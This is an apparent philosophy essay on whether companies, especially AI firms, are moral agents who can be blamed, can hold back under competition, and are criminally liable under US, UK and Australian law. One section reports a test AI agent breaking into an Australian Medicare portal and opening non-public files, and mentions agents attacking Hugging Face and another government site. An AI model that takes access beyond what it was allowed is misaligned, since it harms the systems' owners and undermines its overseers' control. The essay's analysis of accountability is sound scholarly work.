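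Hess has also argued, in *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?*, that a company can be a moral agent in Kant's sense without being conscious. She holds that it can act on principles that everyone could follow, adopt those principles for itself, and follow them out of respect for morality. Kant described this respect as a feeling, so Hess needs to identify something in a company that plays the same role. Her argument counts against Sepinwall's first premise only if every moral agent that breaches a duty without an excuse deserves blame. Sepinwall denies this, since she thinks a company would not be a fit target of blame even if it were a moral agent. Hess's argument therefore supports the claim that companies have duties better than the claim that they can be blamed.

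Stephanie Collins rejects the third premise. In *I, Volkswagen*, she accepts that blameworthiness requires a capacity for moral self-awareness, which robots lack. But companies consist partly of people who feel things. If a manager feels terrible, in her role as manager, about what the company did, Collins thinks the company's own self-awareness can be located in the manager. This has some appeal when the manager did nothing wrong personally, because it is otherwise unclear why she should feel guilty. However, a man may feel ashamed of what his country did before he was born, and it seems simpler to treat that shame as his own feeling about his country than as the country's feeling.

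### Shoemaker on remorse

Someone who breaches a duty without a good excuse is usually an appropriate target of blame. The philosopher David Shoemaker thinks companies are an exception. As Morrison and colleagues explain, he holds that a company can be blameworthy even though it is not an appropriate target of angry blame.

Shoemaker's reason is that an angry person wants remorse, which he defines as "the painful acknowledgement of what I did to you from your perspective". Remorse allows the victim to forgive and stop being angry. He accepts that something in a company might play the role of guilt, but he thinks nothing unfelt could play the role of remorse, because if the company felt no pain, the victim could never be sure that its apology was more than a tactic.

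Morrison and colleagues reply that we can't look inside other people either, so we have to judge their sincerity from evidence, such as whether they make amends and change their behaviour. Shoemaker himself allows that a company might give a credible signal of sincerity. This seems to answer the worry about sincerity, but remorse also involves grasping the harm from the victim's side. A company can learn from its staff what the victim went through, but perhaps only the staff can appreciate it.

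### Being able to answer

Morrison and colleagues base their own account on Stephen Darwall's view that morality depends on the claims people have the authority to make on one another. Suppose Jane tells John that he is harassing her. He might stop because he thinks harassment is bad in general, or because he fears losing his job. For Darwall, John properly recognises Jane only if he stops because she is entitled to demand it. Darwall calls this perspective "second-personal" because it concerns what one person can demand of another when addressing them as "you".

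On this account, a company is a moral agent if and only if it meets three conditions. First, other people must be able to form attitudes such as resentment towards it. Second, they must be able to start a dialogue by expressing those attitudes to it. Third, the company must be able to accept their authority to make claims on it, consider those claims on that basis, and respond by either justifying itself or admitting fault, making amends and changing. None of these conditions requires the company to feel anything, so the account contradicts Sepinwall's first premise.

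Addressing a company is harder than addressing a person. Everyone with a complaint needs a way to reach the company, such as a court, a newspaper or a web form, and the company needs a procedure for passing complaints to the people who make its decisions. Hiring someone to read angry posts is not enough if she doesn't have to pass them on.

Morrison and colleagues compare two groups of people to argue that feelings aren't essential to moral agency. They exclude psychopaths from the moral community because psychopaths don't accept anyone else's authority. They include autistic people who accept that authority but lack the usual emotional responses. But autistic people have feelings, and many feel guilt, so the comparison shows at most that a moral agent can have unusual feelings, not that it can have none.

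The account may also excuse the worst companies. Morrison and colleagues imagine a charity, ImpactCo, whose culture puts its own survival above everything else. When it learns that a staff member has abused children at one of its schools, it covers up the abuse to protect its funding. They conclude that ImpactCo is not a moral agent, because it can't see the children as having any claim on it, but this means that ImpactCo escapes blame because it is too callous. It would be better to ask whether the charity could come to accept the children's claims, for example by changing its leaders or its rules. If so, it has the ability that moral agency requires and is failing to use it. Morrison and colleagues allow for this when they say that companies that justify everything by profit may be unable to recognise other people's authority or may simply be acting immorally.

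### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, and had it research medical spending. According to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

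OpenAI's staff handled the response to the break-in, whether or not the break-in itself was OpenAI's own act. Its security team found the breach while reviewing old test runs after OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September, 29 days later, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff noticed the email about a day and a half later.

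Before then, Australia could not complain because it did not know that anything had happened. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that the breach might never have become known without the email. On the second-personal account, this makes the delay worse, because OpenAI's silence not only left a weakness in the portal unrepaired but also kept Australia from holding the company to account.

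Kwon appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October and began by apologising. He said, "Our response here was not good enough", as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. He explained that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes another explanation, that people at OpenAI "were thinking about this as a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. This fits the September email, parts of which read like a bug report. In Darwall's terms, OpenAI's staff saw a flaw in a server and paid too little attention to whose server it was.

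By October, though, OpenAI had heard Australia's complaint, accepted that it was justified and sent someone with the authority to answer it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear, but a company can speak through any officer its rules authorise. This is good evidence that people can address OpenAI and get an answer, as the second-personal account requires.

### Remorse and public relations

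OpenAI also had selfish reasons to apologise. It is involved in building a huge data centre outside Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. It published its first apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), on 28 September, only after the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had publicly criticised the company.

Selfish reasons do not rule out remorse, since people also apologise partly to save their jobs or marriages. A better test of remorse is what the company does when nobody is watching, or when doing the right thing is expensive. A company that only wants to protect its reputation has little reason to reveal wrongs that outsiders would never discover, or to keep paying for safeguards once the press has lost interest. A remorseful company would do both, and would make amends to those it had wronged even without publicity.

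OpenAI does fairly well on part of this test. It told Australia about the breach, though late, when it could probably have kept quiet. It has also changed how it works. According to KBC, Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training tests, with an alarm that goes off if they use the internet in ways they shouldn't. It also now notifies affected organisations before it fully understands what happened, which Kwon said had enabled it to tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. Information Age reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and says its review of past incidents costs over US$500,000 a day.

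Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI itself, and the company made these changes under heavy public scrutiny. In the New South Wales case, notification was faster, but an agent had again broken in somewhere. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that OpenAI spoke publicly about what it called the "wiki incident" only after Reuters had run a story. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* describes a new task force that will include independent Australian experts and recommend policies for managing the risks of AI agents. This may be useful, but OpenAI's amends are also partly in its own interest, because the task force gives it a say in the rules for its own conduct.

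Promptly reporting such incidents will be weaker evidence of a company's remorse once the law requires it. ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI* reports that in November Albanese announced that companies would have to report them and that a new regulator could impose heavy penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic had acknowledged to parliament that they could still choose whether to report. OpenAI had said that it would welcome mandatory reporting, which suggests some willingness to bind itself, although the government was already considering the idea.

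Even if the apology was only public relations, that would not show that OpenAI is exempt from blame. A person who fakes an apology deserves more blame for it. Insincerity would show that OpenAI is not a moral agent only if the company were incapable of responding any other way.

### Duties without blame

If Sepinwall is right that companies never deserve blame, one might conclude that they have no duties either. John Stuart Mill thought that calling an act wrong implies that the person who did it ought to suffer for it somehow, if only from a bad conscience. Darwall also ties moral obligation to accountability, so on his view a company that nobody can hold accountable can't have obligations.

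But holding a company accountable doesn't require making it feel anything. Australia demanded an explanation from OpenAI and got one, and it could also insist on repairs and better safeguards. If that is enough for accountability, Darwall's view allows companies to have duties. Mill's view is too strict if it limits duties to those who can feel guilt. Someone who lost the ability to feel guilt after a brain injury would still have a duty not to drive drunk, if he understood the danger and could stay out of the car.

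A better argument that duties require feelings starts from the premise that an agent can have a duty not to endanger the public only if it can treat other people's safety as a reason in its own right. Shoemaker thinks that psychopaths understand moral reasons but can't be moved by them, because they can't care about other people. If caring is a feeling, companies can't care either.

However, a company's decision structure can make strangers' safety count against even a profitable plan, and the people who work there can care about that safety without the company itself feeling anything. So a company could have a duty not to endanger the public even if it could not properly be blamed. It would still make sense to say that OpenAI ought to have told Australia about the breach in August, but any resentment would have to be directed at the people in the company who were at fault.

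## Whether a company under competition can hold back

A company can have a duty not to endanger the public only if it is able to hold back from a dangerous course, even a profitable one. This follows from the principle that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do, which philosophers call "ought implies can." A lifeguard with two broken arms has no duty to swim out to a drowning man, though she may have a duty to shout for help. When critics want a company to stop doing something dangerous, it may similarly answer that it exists to make money, that it has no choice in a competitive market, or that a rival would do the same thing if it stopped. Some of these answers are about whether the company can stop, and others are about whether stopping would do any good.

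### Whether a company can care about anything but profit

Suppose a company exists to make a profit, and its managers judge every proposal by what it will earn. They may learn that a product is dangerous, but the danger affects their decisions only through lawsuits and lost sales. Such a company seems able to value only profit. If so, it can't treat strangers' safety as a reason in its own right, and it has no moral duty to them.

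In *Group Agency, Constitutivism and Responsibility*, Altner (2022) points out that people can set up a group to be rational without giving it what moral agency requires. He adds that groups such as companies are partly like tools, because people create them for a purpose and redesign or dissolve them if they stop serving it.

But an agent that values only one thing may still be able to value others. A selfish man has duties to his neighbours because he could consider them. De Haan (2022), in *Collective moral agency and self-induced moral incapacity*, makes a similar point about groups, using the example of a law firm that never settles a case. This is part of the firm's image, and every lawyer there is disposed to fight on. The firm can still settle, because its lawyers are able to do everything settling involves.

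On this view, which is similar to Pettit's, a company can respond to moral reasons if its people can recognise them, raise them with whoever makes the decisions and act on what is decided, even if the company has no moral policies yet.

Frank Hindriks, another philosopher of group agency, sets a higher standard. He thinks a company is a moral agent only if it has moral policies that its members accept and apply, and he worries that competition can crowd these policies out. De Haan replies that Hindriks has described a moral agent that works well, and that a company can be a moral agent without meeting that standard. This seems right, since otherwise a company could escape its duties by ignoring its own policies for long enough.

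A harder case is an investment firm full of ruthless people, where anyone who raises a moral concern risks losing their job. De Haan says the risk is a reason to keep quiet, but that employees can still speak, and their colleagues can listen instead of punishing them. That is plausible for the firm as a whole, though it would be little help to a junior analyst who can't make her colleagues listen.

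Pressure from owners works in much the same way. Suppose the shareholders would replace any board that gave up profits for safety. The board could still hold back a dangerous product until it was replaced, and the shareholders could choose not to replace it. If the shareholders are part of the company, the company can therefore hold back. If they are not, the company is like an employee who can refuse to do something dangerous even though his boss will sack him for refusing.

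### List's argument that groups can have free will

Even a company that could value safety might not be free to act on it. Kendy Hess describes the suspicion that companies are "effectively puppets", moved by outside forces, and competition is an obvious candidate for the force. She rejects this picture, and so does Christian List. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that something has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

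- It is an intentional agent, which pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- It has alternatives, meaning different things that it could do.
- It has control over its actions, because its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

His main subject is AI, but he thinks that companies and other well-organised groups arguably meet these conditions too.

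List determines whether something meets these conditions by looking at how we can best explain its behaviour. When an economist explains why a firm cut its prices, she assumes that it compared several options in light of its goals and picked one. Her explanation makes no sense unless the firm had options. Control requires two further things. The price cut would not have happened if the firm had not decided on it, and it would still have happened if the firm had made the same decision in slightly different circumstances, say with another clerk on duty.

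List thinks that free choices can be predictable. He dislikes alcohol, so his friends know he will order a soft drink in a restaurant, but he could order an alcoholic one. A company that always takes the most profitable option may likewise be making a choice every time.

This argument helps against the idea that companies are puppets, but it leaves a good deal unproved. List denies that a chess computer has free will, because we can explain its moves just as well by treating them as the output of a fixed rule. If a company's conduct followed just as simply from market conditions, he would have to say the same about the company. His argument therefore works best for companies more complicated than the profit-maximising firms of economics textbooks, although he cites the textbook theory as an example of treating firms as agents.

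Free will also isn't enough to make something a moral agent. List thinks great apes probably have free will, but they largely lack the capacity for moral thought that responsibility requires. Even if a company has alternatives in general, it takes a further argument to show that it could have held back on a particular occasion.

### "We cannot stop"

When Martin Luther refused to renounce his criticism of the Catholic Church, he reportedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other". List thinks that Luther could have renounced it, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. When the head of a frontier AI firm says that the firm cannot stop, they probably mean, similarly, that it cannot stop without losing its lead, its investors or its best staff.

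Sometimes a company really can't stop. An AI firm that has published a model for anyone to download can't get the copies back, so it has no duty to do so, though it may have had a duty not to publish the model.

More often, stopping is possible but expensive. De Haan allows that competition can then excuse some of what a company does. He mentions Iris Young's example of the clothing industry, in which smaller firms must keep their costs to a minimum to stay in business, and workers at the end of the supply chain suffer very bad conditions. Perhaps some of these firms do not deserve blame. But competition would excuse only particular conduct, without exempting the firms from responsibility. They would still be moral agents, and they would lose the excuse if the pressure eased.

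The strength of the excuse must depend on the danger as well as the cost. Suppose a haulier will go bankrupt if he pays to repair the brakes on his lorries. It would still be wrong for him to send them out unrepaired. Bankruptcy would be bad for him, his drivers and his creditors, but other people on the road have not agreed to risk their lives to keep him in business. If an AI firm's product could kill a great many people, the firm's survival is an even weaker reason to release it.

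A company can also create this pressure itself, for example by borrowing so much that any delay would ruin it. If it could have foreseen this, its debts are a poor excuse for not holding back.

### "Stopping would not help"

When a company says a rival would release the same product anyway, it is claiming that stopping would achieve nothing, not that it is unable to stop.

A company that holds back can often reduce the danger to the public even if its rivals do not. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1% chance of a disaster that would kill a million people, and that if the firm held back, its rivals would replace nine-tenths of that risk. Holding back would still lower the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points, saving 1,000 lives on average. Rivals may also take longer to release their models, which would give other people time to prepare.

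But if the rivals really would make up all of the risk, the chance of harm is the same whether or not the firm holds back, so the firm seems to impose no risk. Each of its rivals may be able to say the same, however. Dietz (2016), in *What We Together Ought to Do*, notes that climate change may have this structure. Perhaps no single person makes things worse, given what everyone else is doing, but together they clearly do harm.

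One response is that a firm imposes a risk whenever its own model might harm someone, whatever other models would have done. Similarly, a shopkeeper who sells poison to a man he knows to be a murderer is still guilty even if the shop next door would have sold it, because he supplied the poison that the murderer used. Someone who cares only about outcomes will reject this reasoning, since the victim dies either way.

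Another response follows from McCarthy's view that only enough good can justify imposing a risk. Even if holding back would do no good, the firm would still have to show that going ahead does enough good to justify the risk.

### "Stopping would make things worse"

Frank Jackson, who developed the boiling-flask example with Pettit, also describes a group of drivers who are all going too fast. Everyone would be safer if they all slowed down, but none of them can safely slow down alone, because the cars behind would not slow down. So it seems that the drivers together ought to slow down, even though each of them ought to keep up their speed, given what the others will do.

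Dietz discusses a case with a similar structure, which he takes from Allan Gibbard. In Dietz's version, two industrialists each own a supply of a chemical. If both release it into the atmosphere, it will reverse global warming. If neither does, warming will kill millions of people. But the chemical is dangerous in small amounts, so if only one of them releases it, the result will be far worse than global warming. If both stubbornly refuse, each has done the best he could given what the other did, yet it seems obvious that they should not both have refused.

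Dietz concludes that the two together had a decisive reason to release the chemical, though neither had a reason to do so alone. In general, he thinks a person has a reason to do their part in what a group ought to do only if the others will do theirs.

An AI firm might argue that it is more careful than its rivals, so dropping out would leave the most powerful systems in the hands of people who take more risks. Unlike the claim that stopping would not help, this would give the firm a positive reason to continue. If it is true, continuing may be the right thing to do.

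There are several reasons to be cautious about this argument. Every firm can claim to be more careful than its rivals, but they cannot all be right. The firm's own work may also speed up its rivals, who copy its methods and fear falling behind. The comparison with the drivers is also imperfect. A driver who brakes suddenly helps cause the crash, whereas if a firm stops, people at a rival firm would still have to choose to release a dangerous model.

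If a firm continues only because its competitors do, it should be willing to stop if they stop, and it should tell them so. Dietz, following Derek Parfit, points out that if a word from either industrialist would have led both to release the chemical, then each acted wrongly by keeping quiet. Similarly, a driver who can't brake unless the others do can still turn on her hazard lights and slow down gradually.

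### Whether the industry has a duty

The AI industry is not a group agent, so a duty to slow down cannot belong to the industry as a whole. The industry has no procedure for reaching decisions, nobody has the authority to speak for it, and no rule makes one firm's act the act of the industry.

De Haan (2023) argues in *Group agents, moral competence and duty-bearers* that organised groups may be able to bear duties, but that groups with only a shared purpose cannot, because they lack a kind of control over how their goals change. Rival firms hardly share even a purpose, since each wants to beat the others.

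Some philosophers think this view is too strict. Suppose two strangers outside a burning building can save two children, but only by working together. Each can ask what the two of them ought to do, and perhaps that is enough to give them a joint duty. This is plausible for two people who can see each other and have one obvious thing to do, but it is much harder to extend to firms in several countries that disagree about how great the danger is, cannot easily check on each other and may gain by being the last to stop.

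Dietz avoids part of this difficulty by writing about what groups have most reason to do and leaving open whether they are obliged to do it. The groups he discusses need only be able to make an explicit agreement and carry it out. In this sense, "The AI industry ought to slow down" could be true of the people who run the industry, even if the industry itself is not the kind of thing that can breach a duty.

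Each firm can still breach a duty, however. In Virginia Held's example, three pedestrians are to blame for failing to organise themselves. A firm that says it cannot safely stop alone can likewise propose an agreement, let outsiders inspect its work or support a regulator with power over all the firms. The heads of three of these firms signed a joint warning in 2023, so they can agree on some things. An agreement between rivals to delay their products might break competition law, but the firms could ask governments to permit it or to impose the delay.

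### What a pause would show

If a company holds back, that is evidence that it can. If a frontier AI firm stops training its newest model for a month after an accident in testing, the firm must have had some way of deciding to stop, and its engineers must have followed that decision.

One such case is limited evidence that a company can hold back under competition. De Haan says that someone who hits the bullseye once by luck does not have the ability to hit it, because they must succeed in enough of the cases in which they try. Perhaps the firm was able to pause because no rival was close behind. The evidence would be stronger if the firm had also paused when a rival was about to overtake it, or had abandoned a finished model and given up the money it expected to earn.

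A firm's decision to pause would not reveal much about its motives. It might have paused because it worried about harming strangers, because its lawyers worried about lawsuits, or because the model was too unreliable to sell. The motive matters more to whether the firm deserves credit than to whether it has a duty, because a firm that stopped for a selfish reason might have been able to stop for a better one. But if, year after year, a firm held back only when doing so was in its financial interest, we might suspect that its decision structure did not allow it to hold back for any other reason.

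Suppose a firm once promised to pause if its safeguards fell short, and later withdraws the promise because its rivals never made one. This does not show that the firm has become unable to pause. In rewriting the promise, the firm exercises the control over policies and rules that Thomas Donaldson requires of a moral agent. It may have become less willing to accept the losses from pausing, or it may sincerely believe that pausing alone would make things worse. What the firm promises instead partly tests which explanation is right, because a firm that sincerely believes this has every reason to promise that it will pause if its rivals do.

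### Companies that stop looking for danger

A company can hold back from endangering the public only if it notices the danger, and it may be better off not noticing. The essay *Dealing with corporations' ability to undermine their own moral capacity* gives the example of Instagram, whose internal reports described harm to teenagers' mental health. If we punish companies more severely when they knew about the harm they caused, a selfish company will stop researching it.

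AI firms have the same incentive. OpenAI's security team went back through old test runs and found that the company's agent had broken into the Medicare portal. Without that review, the company would not have known about the break-in and would have had nothing to disclose.

Suppose an AI firm closes the team that tests whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon, and six months later unknowingly releases a model that can. Ignorance is often a good excuse, but this firm caused its own ignorance. When it closed the team, it knew that it would keep releasing models and would no longer be able to tell whether they were dangerous in this way. If it had reason to think that such models could be dangerous, it was also wrong to release this one without finding out. Closing the team to save money may be less bad than closing it to avoid unwelcome findings, but ignorance is not a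 good excuse in either case.

This firm is still a moral agent, since it could reopen the team. De Haan is more interested in companies that damage their ability to respond to moral reasons at all. He describes three ways in which a company could do this:

- It bans moral considerations from the agenda, or restricts the agenda so narrowly that nobody can raise them.
- It reorganises itself so that evidence of harm no longer reaches the people who make decisions.
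- It gives all moral questions to a unit with no power over what the company does.

De Haan thinks that a company that has lost its capacity for moral judgment is exempt from responsibility only while the loss lasts. He compares it to a man who hypnotises himself into robbing a bank and shoots a teller during the robbery. Reasoning with the man is pointless while he is under hypnosis. Once he comes round, we can blame him for both the robbery and the shooting, even though he never planned to shoot anyone, because he put himself in that state. A company likewise has a duty to look after its capacity for moral judgment, as Donaldson also held. If it loses this capacity through a careless reorganisation, de Haan counts that as negligence, which may reduce its blame but does not change what it is to blame for.

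A person might damage his brain permanently, but people can always rewrite a company's rules, so De Haan infers that a company can never put itself permanently beyond blame. However, if nobody ever repairs the company, on his view it never becomes responsible for what it did in the meantime.

De Haan may also concede too much when he exempts a company that bans moral considerations. He thinks that a ruthless culture leaves a company's abilities intact because its members can behave differently. But if members can also repeal the ban, it is unclear why the ban would remove those abilities. De Haan answers that no one can succeed in raising a moral concern while the ban is in force. That seems convincing if repeal would take years, but much less so if the board could repeal the ban in an afternoon. In that case, it is more natural to say that the company could have held back all along.

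*Dealing with corporations' ability to undermine their own moral capacity* focuses more on how to prevent such companies from appearing than on whether they are to blame. It proposes that the law should punish companies for the harm they do whether or not they are capable of moral judgment, and punish them further if they have failed to maintain that capacity. The law would also require companies to have a minimal capacity for moral judgment before they could incorporate, so that they could understand this requirement. Punishing a company that lacks this capacity would not show that it deserved blame, but the threat of punishment could influence even a company that cares only about profit by giving it a reason to keep its researchers.

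## How the law attributes fault to a company

Courts convict companies of crimes, including some that require intention or gross carelessness, without first deciding whether companies are moral agents. A company has no mind that a jury can examine in the usual way, so the law has to specify what counts as the company's fault. Some rules treat a particular person's act and state of mind as the company's own, which lawyers call attribution. Under other rules, the fault lies in how the company organised its work.

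These rules can lead to different verdicts on the same deaths. Suppose an AI firm with 3,000 staff sells hospitals a system that recommends drug doses. The firm's procedures require a test on children's doses before every update. A product manager with a team of twelve is behind schedule, so she skips the test and releases the update. The system recommends far too much of one drug, and four children die. The test would have caught the error. Assume that she was careless enough to be guilty of manslaughter herself, that nobody above her knew, and that the firm normally enforces its testing rules.

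### Answering for any employee

Under a rule called *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer", American federal courts hold a company guilty of a crime that an employee commits while doing their job, if the employee means at least partly to benefit the company. The leading case is *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). The railroad had published a rate of 23 cents per 100 pounds for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit. Its traffic managers agreed to refund 5 cents to keep the sugar from going by water. Federal law forbade such rebates, and the trial court fined the railroad $108,000 and its assistant traffic manager $6,000.

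The railroad objected that the fine would really fall on innocent shareholders, and that neither they nor the board had authorised a crime. The US Supreme Court upheld the conviction. Employers already had to pay damages for wrongs their agents committed at work, and the Court thought that holding them criminally liable went "only a step farther". The traffic managers had authority to set rates, so their knowledge and purposes could count as the railroad's.

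Federal courts later applied the rule broadly. According to *Seeing the elephant*, an article on corporate moral agency, the employee can hold any rank, and the company can be guilty even if the employee disobeyed its express instructions. So the AI firm would be guilty of any federal crime that its product manager committed by releasing the update, because she was doing her job and wanted the firm to meet its deadline. The firm's testing rules would not be a defence.

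But manslaughter is usually a state crime. Many states follow the Model Penal Code, under which a company is guilty of most serious crimes only if its board or a high-ranking manager took part in the crime or recklessly tolerated it. In those states, the firm would probably escape conviction.

### Looking for a directing mind

English courts have long held companies liable for their employees' offences when the offence requires no fault. *Corporate Criminal Liability under the Crime and Policing Bill 2025* gives the example of a London grocer's company in 1902. A shop worker in Richmond sold a customer butter that was not of the quality she had asked for, and the court convicted the company. For offences that require fault, English judges developed the identification doctrine, under which a company is guilty only if someone who counts as its "directing mind and will" is guilty.

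*Tesco v Nattrass* (1971) shows how few people's faults count as the company's own. A Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price, ran out of the cheaper packs and charged a customer the full price. The shop's manager had failed to check the shelves. Tesco had a defence if it had taken proper care and the fault was "another person's". The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the shop manager was another person. It reasoned that only people at the top of a company act *as* the company, and that everyone else acts for it.

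In a large company, even the chief executive's fault may not count as the company's. In 2018 the High Court refused to let prosecutors revive fraud charges against Barclays over a 2008 fundraising, because the executives involved had needed the board's approval for the deal. (The courts later cleared every executive who stood trial.) The AI firm's product manager ranks far below those executives, so the firm is not guilty under this doctrine. The Herald prosecution failed under the same doctrine. The UK government's *Equality Impact Assessment* for a later reform accepted that the doctrine fell harder on small businesses, where it is easier to find one person in control.

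### Reading the rule from the statute

*Meridian Global Funds v Securities Commission* (1995) takes a more flexible approach. Two of Meridian's investment managers used money under its control to buy a large stake in a New Zealand company, without telling the board. A statute required anyone with a stake that large to disclose it as soon as they knew they had it. Meridian argued that it had not known about the stake because its board had not.

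The Privy Council, a court in London that then heard appeals from New Zealand, ruled against Meridian. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that Parliament wanted the market to find out quickly who was buying, and that this purpose would fail if a company could stay silent whenever its board paid too little attention to its investment managers. The court therefore treated the chief investment officer's knowledge as Meridian's for this statute.

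If a statute required AI firms to test each update before release, a court could use the same reasoning to treat the product manager's failure to test as the firm's. Otherwise a firm could avoid the requirement by leaving the tests to junior staff. But the firm would probably not be guilty of manslaughter if an untested update killed someone. Lord Hoffmann said that a company does not become guilty of manslaughter merely because an employee it authorised to drive a lorry killed someone by driving recklessly.

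### The senior-manager rule

Parliament has since widened the range of people whose crimes count as the company's. From December 2023, a company was guilty of certain economic crimes, such as fraud and bribery, if a senior manager committed them while acting within their actual or apparent authority. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 replaced that rule with one that covers every criminal offence. The new rule applies to conduct from 29 June 2026, and *Section 250* (Hargreaves, 2026) confirmed in July that it was in force.

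A senior manager is anyone, whatever their job title, who plays a significant role in managing, or making decisions about, the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing, suggests that heads of division and regional managers may qualify. When the briefing appeared in May, prosecutors had brought no cases under the 2023 rule, so no court had ruled on who counts as a senior manager under it.

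The manager does not need permission to commit the crime. According to Travers Smith, another law firm, it is enough that the manager had authority to do that type of act. Under the new rule, according to Red Lion Chambers' *Red Lion Fraud Breakfast Summary Note* (2026), the crime need not be strictly business-related, benefit the company or require intent, and the company cannot defend itself by showing that its procedures were adequate.

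This leads to odd results. *Corporate Criminal Liability under the Crime and Policing Bill 2025* gives the example of a senior manager who breaks the speed limit because the directors have told her to reach a hotel in time to sign a deal. Her company would be guilty of speeding. If she married a business rival to bring the two firms closer while already married to someone else, her company might even be guilty of bigamy. Slaughter and May add that a company might be guilty of fraud when one of its senior managers steals from it.

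The AI firm's product manager leads twelve people out of 3,000, so she is probably not a senior manager and the firm is probably not guilty. If she ran its whole hospital business, she probably would be one. Even then, it is unclear whether the firm would be guilty of manslaughter. Section 250 makes an organisation guilty of any offence that its senior manager commits in this way, but section 20 of the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007* abolished her offence, manslaughter by gross negligence, for companies. A court would have to decide whether the newer Act restores it.

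### Fault in the organisation

The 2007 Act replaced the abolished offence, which depended on finding a director at fault, with one that does not require any guilty individual. Under its opening section, *Corporate manslaughter and corporate homicide*, an organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed to the person who died. A breach is gross if the conduct falls far below what can reasonably be expected of the organisation in the circumstances. The jury may consider whether attitudes and accepted practices within the organisation encouraged the failure.

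Under the Act, a company is guilty only if the way its senior management organised its activities was a substantial element in the breach. The AI firm's executives set up a sensible test and normally enforced it, so one manager's lapse would not make the firm guilty.

In a second version of the case, the executives receive a monthly report showing that teams are skipping safety tests, but they keep paying bonuses for meeting release dates. None of them knows about this particular update, and none does anything bad enough to be a crime on its own. The product manager skips the test as before, and the same children die. A jury could well find the firm guilty of corporate manslaughter.

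The cases so far show little about how the Act works in a large firm. The first company convicted under it was Cotswold Geotechnical, in 2011, after a young geologist died when the pit where he was taking soil samples collapsed. Nobody else stood trial, because the company's only director was seriously ill. But he ran the company himself, so prosecutors could have tried to identify it with him under the old law. Individual and corporate fault overlapped almost completely in the case of Greenfeeds Ltd, where the courts convicted the company of corporate manslaughter, a senior manager of gross negligence manslaughter and her husband, a director, of a lesser offence (Kingsley Napley, 2026).

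Australia's federal Criminal Code of 1995 addresses culture more directly. When an offence requires intention, knowledge or recklessness, prosecutors can prove this against a company by showing that its corporate culture "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" the breach, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law. The Code defines culture as an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice in the company or in the relevant part of it. This lets a jury find a company at fault despite its written rules if nobody follows them. Prosecutors have rarely used these provisions, partly because a culture is hard to prove.

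Australian states handle most homicides, so applying the Code to the AI firm means assuming that recklessly releasing a dangerous medical system is a federal offence. The firm that rewarded people for skipping its tests would then probably be guilty, while the one that enforced them probably would not.

Another approach is the failure-to-prevent offence. Under the UK's Bribery Act 2010, a company is guilty if someone working for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless the company can show it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Parliament later added similar offences for helping people to evade tax and, in 2023, for fraud. In 2018, a jury rejected this defence in the case of Skansen, a refurbishment firm with about thirty staff, whose managing director had agreed to pay bribes for contracts. Skansen had argued that a small firm in an open-plan office did not need elaborate controls.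 The firm had stopped trading and had no assets by then, so the judge imposed no penalty.

None of these offences covers the children's deaths in the invented case. If the product manager had told hospitals that the update had passed its test, to keep their business, she might have committed fraud. The firm would then have to show that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, but a conviction would be for the lie, not the deaths.

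British health and safety law is closer to a duty not to endanger. Since 1974, it has required employers to run their businesses without exposing outsiders to health or safety risks, as far as is reasonably practicable. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld a conviction of the Science Museum's trustees over a poorly maintained cooling tower that could have spread legionnaires' disease. Prosecutors did not have to prove that anyone had breathed in the bacteria. If this duty covers the AI firm's updates, the firm that tolerated skipped tests probably broke it before the children died.

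### Borrowed fault and the company's own

The verdicts in the two versions of the case are:

| Rule | One manager skips an enforced test | Executives tolerate skipped tests |
|---|---|---|
| Respondeat superior (US federal crimes) | Guilty | Guilty |
| Directing mind (*Tesco*) | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Statute's purpose (*Meridian*) | Depends on the statute | Depends on the statute |
| Senior manager (UK, 2026) | Probably not guilty | Probably not guilty |
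| Corporate manslaughter (UK) | Not guilty | Probably guilty |
| Corporate culture (Australia) | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty |
| Failure to prevent (UK) | Does not cover the deaths | Does not cover the deaths |
| Health and safety duty (UK) | Not guilty if its precautions were reasonable | Probably guilty |

Under each of respondeat superior, *Tesco*, *Meridian* and the senior-manager rule, the verdict is the same in both versions, because the same employee committed the same crime. All four attribute a person's fault to the company, and they differ mainly in whose fault can be attributed. Someone who thinks only individuals are ever responsible, such as Velasquez, can accept any of them, as long as there is a guilty person and a practical reason to make the company pay.

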